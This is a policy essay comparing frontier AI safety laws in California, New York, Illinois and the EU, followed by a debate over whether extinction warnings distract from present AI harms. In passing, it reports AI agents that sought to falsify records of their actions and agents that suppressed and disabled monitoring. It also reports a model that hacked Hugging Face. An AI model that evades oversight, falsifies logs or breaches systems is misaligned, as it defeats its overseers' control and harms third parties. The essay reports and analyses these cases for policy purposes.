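California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, mainly requires developers above its threshold to publish their safety plans, follow them, and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. They don't need anyone's permission to release a model. New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53, but their laws don't start until 2027, and some Illinois duties don't start until 2028. The European Union's rules for models with systemic risk already apply and go further.

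### Safety frameworks

The main duty in SB 53 falls on large frontier developers, the ones that also meet the revenue test. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. According to the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the framework has to cover ten topics, including:

- how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and what it does if the answer is yes
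- how it reviews its precautions before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft
- how it uses outside experts
- how it manages the risks of its own internal use, including models that get around oversight.

Because of the last item, SB 53 covers some dangers that arise before release, as the Hugging Face attack did. Every three months or so, a large developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from internal use.

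The statute lists topics a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to promise on each. It sets no minimum level of security for model weights, for example. A company that breaks its own framework violates the law, so a company that promises less has fewer ways to violate it. Suppose one developer promises outside testing of every new model and skips it once, while another promises only to consider outside testing and never does any. Only the first could owe a penalty, of up to $1 million.

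Publication should weaken this perverse incentive, since journalists, customers and rivals can compare frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. The first public dispute came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that a watchdog group claimed OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and that the company disputed this. Such disputes are likely to recur, because developers write the standard they are held to and can word it loosely.

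### Assessing a model before release

SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. Most leading companies already published similar documents, which they can use to comply if the documents contain the required information.

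No American state requires a developer to hold back a model that fails its assessment. SB 1047 and an early version of New York's RAISE Act would have required this, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to a limited set of vetted organisations. No authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and another company might have released the model to everyone. SB 53 comes closest to such a power, because the state can fine a developer that breaks a promise in its own framework to withhold dangerous models.

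The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines for violations since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. It asks for outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find suitable experts.

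### Reporting incidents

SB 53 recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

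The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

These definitions help explain why California did not count the Hugging Face attack. It killed and injured nobody, and there is no sign that it did anything like $1 billion in damage. Some of the agents looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, but deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks it was a mistake that the law did not cover the attack, according to Pho.

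A later discovery at OpenAI comes closer. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company reported in October 2026 that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Even here, the developer has to judge whether the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it has an obvious reason to conclude that it doesn't.

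New York and Illinois cover the same four kinds of incident but give developers only 72 hours to report them. The EU's definition is much broader. Under its code of practice, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the AI Act, though future incidents may not be.

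The public will learn little from the American reports. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting by January 2027. This protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid, but outsiders won't be able to tell which developer had a given problem.

### Whistleblowers and auditors

Officials who cannot inspect a laboratory depend on its employees to report problems. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to punish or silence certain employees who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone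 who reports through it.

The whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the billing system who notices something alarming has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. So does a safety researcher who thinks a chatbot is harming teenagers, unless that danger also meets the definition of catastrophic risk. But unlike the rest of the act, this part covers dangers from any general-purpose model at a frontier developer, including one trained with less than 10^26 operations, so it partly fills the gap that Anthropic's disclosure revealed.

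New York's amended act has no whistleblower provisions. The EU relies on a separate directive that protects people who report many kinds of wrongdoing.

California does not require an outside audit. Legislators added that requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will therefore depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism is fair, although the risk summaries that developers send to the state give officials a little more information.

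Illinois will be the first state to require yearly audits, starting in 2028. Under the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the state has no explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. Because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework and the law's other disclosure rules, rather than whether its models are safe, a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

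### Penalties and dates

Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect the fine. Smaller frontier developers have to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the act sets no fine if they don't, and the privacy lawyer Haley Fine notes in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that it does not specify any enforcement against them.

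A $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, which has revenue just above $500 million. The EU can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe as much as €600 million. New York's penalties were originally much larger than California's, with a maximum of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that, but the 2026 amendment cut both figures by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

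| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Safety framework | Required now | From 2027 | From 2028 | Required now |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Not in the act | Yes | Separate directive |
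| Outside checks | Developer discloses any it used | Developer discloses any it used | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover |

New York's act also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power to add duties, a difference that may matter more over time. Large developers will pay for New York's office, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fee arrangement in Illinois.

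### What counts as a catastrophe

Nearly all these American duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is almost identical in the three states. A harm has to pass several tests before a developer must plan for it:

- **Model.** A frontier model must be involved, and the developer's work with it must materially contribute to the harm.
- **Size.** More than 50 people must die or be badly hurt, or the property destroyed, damaged or lost must be worth over $1 billion. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count.
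- **Single incident.** The deaths, injuries or damage must all come from one incident.
- **Conduct.** The model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

A risk also doesn't count if it comes from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful activity by the federal government.

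The conduct test excludes some large harms. If a frontier model gave a hospital network bad dosing advice and 60 patients died, the harm would be large enough and might well count as a single incident. But SB 53 would not treat it as a catastrophe, because bad advice is not a weapon, an escape from control or one of the listed crimes.

The EU's list of harms is longer than SB 53's. According to CSIS, the EU's code of practice also covers large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado describes the code more narrowly, as covering weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. On either description, a developer has to consider some harms in Europe that it could ignore under SB 53.

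### Five cases

The table shows what would happen to five kinds of harm in California.

| Case | Does SB 53 apply? | What other law applies? | Where does protection run out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool marks down women | No | Federal and state discrimination law, state rules on automated decisions | Applicants may not find out why they lost |
| A chatbot contributes to a teenager's suicide | Almost certainly not | State chatbot law, negligence, product liability | Some general-purpose chatbots may fall outside the chatbot law |
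| Someone makes a sexual deepfake with a small open model | No | Federal and state laws on intimate images | The maker may be anonymous, and anyone can keep using the model |
| One AI-aided cyberattack costs $1.2 billion | Only if it passes the conduct and property tests | Computer-crime law, negligence | The attacker may be abroad, and the losses may exceed what anyone can pay |
| 10,000 separate frauds cost $2 billion in all | Probably not | Fraud, theft and consumer-protection law | No clear duty makes the developer look for the pattern |

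#### The hiring tool

SB 53 would not apply even if the employer had built its tool on a frontier model. Fine points out that connecting software to someone else's model is not training one, and that adjusting the model would rarely bring a business near the threshold.

An applicant can still sue under ordinary discrimination law, which applies whether a person or a program made the decision. But evidence is hard to get, because a rejected applicant may not know that software ranked her, let alone how it ranked the others. Maldonado lists newer laws that deal with automated decisions more directly, including a Colorado statute, California's rules and amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act. The Illinois amendments require employers to tell people when they use AI in such decisions.

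#### The suicide

One death is far below SB 53's threshold of more than 50. Suppose that 51 teenagers killed themselves over a year after talking to the same chatbot. The total would be high enough, but the deaths would probably count as separate incidents, and encouraging suicide is not clearly among the kinds of conduct the law lists. A family's lawyer might argue that the developer had lost control of the model, because a loss of control that causes even one death or injury must be reported. That would be difficult to argue if the chatbot was working as designed, and even if the argument succeeded, the developer would only have to report the incident.

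California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is much more useful here. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and lets people sue if a violation injures them. A court may have to decide how far the law's definition of a companion chatbot covers general-purpose assistants.

#### The deepfake

SB 53 covers only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and a small image model needs a tiny fraction of that. The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. California also lets victims sue people who make or share them.

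Duties on a frontier developer would help least in this case, because the developer of an open model cannot police its users, while a platform can at least delete the picture.

#### The cyberattack

Whether the $1.2 billion attack qualifies depends on facts that investigators might need months to establish. It would probably not qualify if a criminal chose the targets and directed a frontier model step by step, because a person was overseeing the model. It could qualify if the criminal gave a group of agents a goal and let them pursue it without oversight, or if the agents had escaped their developer's control.

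Lawyers would then argue about the damage. Suppose the destroyed data and equipment cost $900 million, and a fall in the victim's share price accounted for another $300 million. The fall in share price doesn't count, so the total is $900 million, below the threshold. Lawyers could also argue about lost sales, because the act covers intangible property but does not explain how to value it.

If the attack did qualify, the developer would have to report it. The developer would face a fine under SB 53 only if it had failed in a duty, such as reporting the attack or following its own framework. SB 53 would give the victim no compensation, so the victim would have to sue under ordinary law. AB 316, a 2025 California law, helps a little by barring developers and users of AI from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

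#### The frauds

Together, the 10,000 frauds cost twice the definition's $1 billion threshold, but the average loss is only $200,000. An average fraud would have to be 5,000 times larger to reach the threshold on its own. The frauds also fail the conduct test if people direct them and use AI only to write the messages or imitate voices.

A possible exception is a case where one group of agents carried out all the frauds without supervision. SB 53 does not define "incident", so the attorney general might argue that the whole campaign was a single incident. Nobody has tested this argument in court, and it would not cover 10,000 frauds by unrelated criminals who used the same model.

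Fraud is already illegal, so victims have rights against the criminals, but those rights may be of little use if the criminals are anonymous or abroad. The developer is in a better position than any victim to notice that thousands of accounts are generating similar lies, but SB 53 does not require it to look for this. The wider question of whether society should treat many small harms as one large risk also matters to the debate over distraction.

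### Does the separate tier cause the gaps?

The gaps have two causes. Any tier that applies only to very large models will miss the hiring tool and the deepfake. The suicide and the frauds could involve a frontier model, but SB 53 misses them because legislators chose a definition of catastrophe that excludes them. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, one person's death can be a serious incident, so the developer of a model with systemic risk may have to report a suicide that its model helped cause. A separate tier can cover some present harms, though reporting a death falls far short of preventing it.

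Repealing SB 53 would not help the victims in any of the five cases. The statute adds to other legal duties and does "not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". It overrides city and county rules made since 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but such rules would be unlikely to cover biased hiring or deepfakes.

California enacted more than a dozen AI laws in the legislative season that produced SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* puts the compliance dates for the state's AI laws between January 2026 and 2028, so some of the protections do not apply yet.

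Florida has no frontier law, so it has had to use more general law against chatbots. When it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT in June 2026, it sued under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and also claimed negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times the $2,500 that California seeks in its suit against OpenAI, according to Xinhua. General law can be forceful, and at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harms from its chatbot before California sued over the hack, according to Boone.

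But Florida has to convince a court, after people have been hurt, that OpenAI was careless or deceptive or that its product was defective. California's chatbot law requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal users before any harm occurs, which makes a violation much easier to prove. A similar law would help a child in Florida, while the absence of a frontier law does not. A state can pass a chatbot law with or without a frontier law. Colorado, for example, has a statute on automated decisions but no frontier law, while Illinois has laws of both kinds.

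These comparisons are good evidence that a separate tier does not legally prevent other protections, but they cannot show whether California would have passed a stronger chatbot law if its legislators had spent less time on catastrophic risk.

Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, would keep the two kinds of law separate, because a frontier law that also covered discrimination and surveillance would become a catch-all. That seems right for hiring and deepfakes, where an employer or a platform is close to the harm and can act on it. It works less well for fraud, because laws about use do little to stop criminals and laws about catastrophe don't require developers to address fraud. A separate duty for developers to look for and report large-scale fraud could fill this gap. Basing that duty on the number of people who use a service would make more sense than basing it on training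 compute, since a cheap model with 100 million users may help more swindlers than an expensive one that hardly anyone uses.

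## How a focus on superintelligence could crowd out present harms

The distraction argument holds that attention to superintelligence uses up things that people harmed by ordinary AI need, such as legislators' time, front-page news coverage or donors' money. No frontier AI law repeals these people's protections, so the attention could leave them worse off only by using up such resources. Critics have made several different versions of the argument.

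### The argument in 2023

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objected that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. It argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once.

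That June, Nature published *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, the editorial that Huw Price later answered with his *Challenger* example. It argued that doomsday talk is harmful for two reasons. First, it encourages countries to compete to build an all-powerful machine, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Second, it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and leaves other communities out. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, quoted the editorial's conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and described it as one of several attempts to set aside the question of existential risk.

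Several well-known critics made related points:

- Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, saw the talk as a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. She doubted the credibility of anyone who switched from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers.
- Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, pointed out that the executives raising the alarm were people who could pause AI if they wanted to.
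- Joy Buolamwini, whose research showed that face-recognition software made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women, argued in *Unmasking AI* (2023) that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention.
- The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in *The AI Con* (2025) that "doomers" and "boosters" are two sides of the same coin. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, quote the passage, which says that both groups believe powerful, autonomous AI is inevitable.

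Only Buolamwini's point is strictly about superintelligence drawing attention away from present harms. Whittaker's is about hypocrisy, and an executive can be hypocritical without taking anything from the victims of a biased hiring tool. Bender and Hanna mainly dispute the forecast of superintelligence. If they are right that it is a fantasy, any effort spent on it is wasted, but that doesn't show the effort would otherwise have gone to present harms.

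Some people in the industry have used the argument too. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems with AI deserved full attention and that he was sceptical of speculative predictions. Meta was publishing the weights of its models at the time, so it had a lot to lose from strict frontier rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on doomsday scenarios at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Companies can benefit from either side of this dispute, so a speaker's financial interest is a poor guide to who is right.

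### The dispute of September 2026

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, that talk of superintelligence turns questions about corporate accountability, lost jobs and bias into abstract puzzles. His examples of what people overlook include warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements and monitor their bathroom breaks, and content moderators who suffer psychological trauma from the material they have to watch.

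He also claimed that every moment spent debating how to control a machine that doesn't exist is a moment not spent on algorithms that harm millions today. The same is true of time spent on any other activity, so the point would matter only if the people in the debate would otherwise have been working on present harms.

Nine months later, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. He wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post passed 150 million views, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". Within days,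 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for AI development to slow down.

Critics responded quickly. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk a highly convenient way to avoid addressing known harms, whether or not the executives believed it. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But that opposition grew despite years of warnings about extinction, so the warnings can't have been a very effective distraction. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) treated the warnings as a way to tell investors how important the technology is.

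Others on the left disagreed. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Phillips (2026) replied to people who call the alarm "criti-hype", meaning criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps the companies that sell it. He thought the danger was real even if the companies also exaggerate. He wrote after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI research until the United States has a strict safety regime. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) likewise wanted people to be afraid and governments to regulate aggressively.

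#### Are the warnings a tactic?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects the idea that AI companies warn of extinction to advertise their products, distract from other harms or get rules that shut out competitors. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe outcome. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when he had no job in technology. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested.

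This is strong evidence that most of the warnings are sincere, and several critics accept that they are. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith. But a sincere warning can still displace other news, so Alexander's evidence weakens the claim that the warnings are a plot and does little to rebut the argument that they are a distraction.

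### Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction

Few academics had examined the argument closely before Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it from newspaper articles, blog posts and interviews. In slightly simplified form, their version is:

1. Discourse about existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype and investment.
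   - Technology executives dominate public debate about AI policy while they advocate self-regulation.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist in the future.
2. If the discourse has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether existential-risk discourse causes it, and whether it would take attention from current harms. They concluded that the argument is largely unsupported. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk and published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His employer therefore has a stake in the answer, though readers can check the paper's reasoning for themselves.

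**Hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry about AI. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, believes instead that each warning of doom brings in billions more from venture capitalists. ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, and Marcus gives no comparison that would separate the effect of the warnings from that of better products. Even if he is right, more investment need not mean less protection from present harms.

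Swoboda and colleagues argue that technology executives dominate policy debates because they are rich and powerful, as tobacco and energy executives did, even though those industries usually played down their risks. They also point out that academics, politicians and civil-society figures signed the extinction statement. This only partly answers *Nature*, because a debate between executives and professors can still exclude warehouse workers.

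There is little evidence on whether the way companies talk about AI risk draws attention away from present harms. Google's chief executive called his company's biased and historically inaccurate AI images "unacceptable", but a company may apologise for an embarrassing product and still prefer to discuss other issues with legislators. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to risks.

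Swoboda and colleagues cite Governor Newsom, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risk. That was good evidence in January 2025, but Newsom signed SB 53 later that year, and New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. Political leaders now write bills about catastrophic risk. California also passed more than a dozen other AI laws in the same season, so these bills don't show that lawmakers were distracted from present harms.

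The paper disputes the second premise, arguing that attention to one issue does not always reduce attention to another. Its main empirical support is a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in current harms had held steady or grown. The authors call some of this evidence suggestive and concede that some trade-offs exist.

Their verdict seems fair for the argument as its supporters usually make it, but the list of effects leaves out researchers' careers and their funders' priorities, which O'Sullivan emphasises. And even if interest in present harms grew, it might have grown faster without the talk of extinction.

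### Share and amount

If attention to AI grows from 100 units to 150, and attention to present harms grows from 60 to 75, the share for present harms falls from 60% to 50% even though the amount rises by a quarter. A report that present harms are losing ground and a report that interest in them is at a record high could then both be true.

To know whether existential risk displaced anything, one would have to compare the 75 units with what present harms would have received if nobody had raised the larger fear:

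| Present harms without the larger fear | Present harms with it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | Gain of 15 |
| 75 | 75 | None |
| 90 | 75 | Loss of 15 |

All three rows fit the observed rise from 60 to 75. In the bottom row, attention to present harms grew despite displacement, so a rising count does not refute the distraction argument. A falling share does not prove it either, since the share also falls in the top row.

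The share of attention a topic gets matters in itself only where total attention is fixed. If a committee can hold ten hearings a year and gives two more to superintelligence, it has two fewer for everything else. Even then, the two lost hearings may have been about farm policy rather than a present AI harm such as deepfakes.

Coxon's post caused a sudden surge of interest that newspapers and legislators had not planned for, so researchers could use it to look for displacement. They could count articles on deepfakes and biased decisions in the weeks before and after the post, and compare any change with coverage of a similar subject that the surge should not have affected, such as privacy on social media. If coverage of AI's present harms fell while coverage of privacy held steady, that would be good evidence of displacement in the news. Showing a lasting effect on policy would require more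 evidence, such as a chatbot bill that lost its hearing to a superintelligence bill, or an agency that moved staff from discrimination cases to frontier models.

### Where attention could run short

Present harms can lose attention in one place without losing it in another. For example, a newspaper may drop a story about biased software while its readers worry about bias as much as ever.

#### Public concern

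People can worry about two things at once, and news that AI might be dangerous in one way could easily make them more suspicious of it in general. In survey experiments by researchers in Zurich, headlines about existential risk did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Arvind Narayanan, who regards AI as a normal technology, has said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He doubts that distraction has happened either in individual opinions or in the coalitions that influence policy.

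#### News space

Displacement is more likely in news coverage, since a front page has room for only a few stories. Ball writes that predictions of doom or utopia will always get more clicks than accounts of AI as a useful tool that also produces a lot of rubbish. He lists fraud, AI-made child abuse images, copyright violations and political deepfakes among the dangers that need urgent legislation.

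But the September dispute also gave the critics an audience. Lennard, Ball and several others published articles about present harms because so many people were discussing extinction. KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026) was tied to Anthropic's stock-market debut that November and quotes Bender on harms to the environment, workers, education and health care. Whether such articles made up for the stories that editors dropped is an empirical question.

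Coverage can also direct blame away from the people responsible, even when the event has already happened. Ball objects to reports that OpenAI's model "went rogue" when it hacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had turned off safeguards and accidentally left a route to the internet. In a WIRED interview that Moskovitz (2026) quoted, Gebru asked whether a bridge can decide to collapse. When a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly. This is a good criticism of the language, but that language did not stop California from blaming OpenAI in court.

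#### Legislators' time

O'Sullivan's best evidence is about how strong the obligations are, not how many there are. President Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned civil rights and labour, but he thinks it placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce on frontier AI, and even the European Union's AI Act, which he admits tries to regulate present harms, has a section on the risks of the largest models.

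Swoboda and colleagues cite the same American order as evidence that politicians did not neglect bias, fraud and job losses. Both descriptions are accurate. Counting topics is not enough to judge an order's priorities, because it can mention ten present harms and still direct most of its legal force at one future risk. But we can't tell from strict duties on large developers whether the government would otherwise have imposed strict duties on employers. We need the legislative record to determine how often one kind of rule displaced the other.

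#### Money and talent

O'Sullivan argues that funding from the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, has made working on existential risk a more attractive career than working on present harms. In O'Sullivan's account, young researchers choose the work that offers more money and prestige. Marcus guesses that people who warn of doom have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more.

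A doctoral student who writes a thesis on existential risk cannot also write one on present harms. The effect on the whole field, though, depends on where the money and people would otherwise have gone. Suppose donors give $100 million to research on existential risk. If $20 million of it would otherwise have funded work on biased or deceptive AI, that work has lost $20 million. If the rest would have gone to pandemic prevention, it should not count as a loss to work on present harms. The total raised is therefore the most that work on present harms could have lost in funding, and the actual loss is probably much smaller, because many donors to this research came to AI through their interest in existential risk.

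#### Companies' choice of subject

Companies may also choose to discuss superintelligence because it is a more comfortable subject than their current products. Gebru said in October 2026 that technology leaders market their systems as all-powerful "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and lobby for self-regulation to avoid liability under existing laws. Goodman (2026) reports in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* that AI executives had just signed voluntary safety standards with President Trump. But OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules in September 2026, which does not fit Gebru's description well.

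In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) argues that hype is harmful because it concentrates power and resources in the industry, spreads AI quickly and leaves the public with little say. He does not think the main issue is whether the companies' claims are accurate. On this account, even a correct prediction of superintelligence could do damage if it persuaded governments to leave decisions to the companies that made the prediction.

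The clearest test case is OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, the April 2026 plan that the Competitive Enterprise Institute criticised for centralised coordination. It proposed public wealth funds, shorter working weeks and other changes to prepare for superintelligence, and Altman compared it to the New Deal. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out that such changes would be very hard to enact and would not happen on their own. He wrote that, on that reading, the plan was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). The worry seems to be that a company can look responsible by supporting reforms too large to happen soon, while nothing restrains it.

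OpenAI described the ideas as a starting point for discussion and invited others to refine, challenge or choose among them through the democratic process. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that had clashed with OpenAI over SB 53, thought the plan was a real improvement on earlier documents and praised its suggestions on audits, incident reports and limits on some uses of AI. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, thought the plan should be taken seriously but warned against letting OpenAI decide the outcome of a discussion it had started.

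Political spending by people at OpenAI is better evidence for the charge than the vagueness of the company's ideas. Greg Brockman, its president, was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Calvin complained that the group was attacking politicians for policies OpenAI now endorsed. But the RAISE Act regulates the most powerful AI. If grand talk of superintelligence shielded the campaign from criticism, it helped to obstruct such rules, and their supporters had reason to complain as well as the victims of present harms. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, which counts against the charge of nihilism, although it did so only after its own agents had hacked Hugging Face.

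### How the two concerns can help each other

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh rejects the assumption that existential risk and present harms are separate subjects. The paper distinguishes decisive risk, an abrupt catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative risk, which builds up through smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption. Each of these harms makes society a little less able to cope with the others, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

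For example, fabricated videos might lead people to distrust all recordings, and AI-aided fraud might lead them to ignore messages from their bank or government. Neither would threaten humanity, but if an engineered disease then began to spread, officials would have to persuade people who no longer believed what they saw or heard. On this view, someone who cares only about existential risk still has a reason to fight fraud and deepfakes.

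Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) describes a near miss from that year. An American military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship, and the chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had taken off as part of an operation to board the ship before officials discovered the error. The article presents this as a current danger that people forget while they worry about superintelligence. The case should also interest people who worry about extinction, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons.

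Accumulative risk is a weaker reason to protect people whose suffering doesn't spread. A woman who loses a job because of a biased program deserves a remedy even if her case has no effect on whether civilisation survives. If funders help her only because bias might contribute to a collapse, they will stop once someone shows that it doesn't.

The two concerns also share some remedies. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, 2023) that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. An auditor who can enter a lab to check its security can also check whether it investigated complaints about a chatbot's effect on teenagers. An incident-reporting office can collect reports about both concerns. But the law has to be broad enough to allow this. A teenager's suicide can count as a serious incident under the EU's rules, but almost certainly doesn't under California's.

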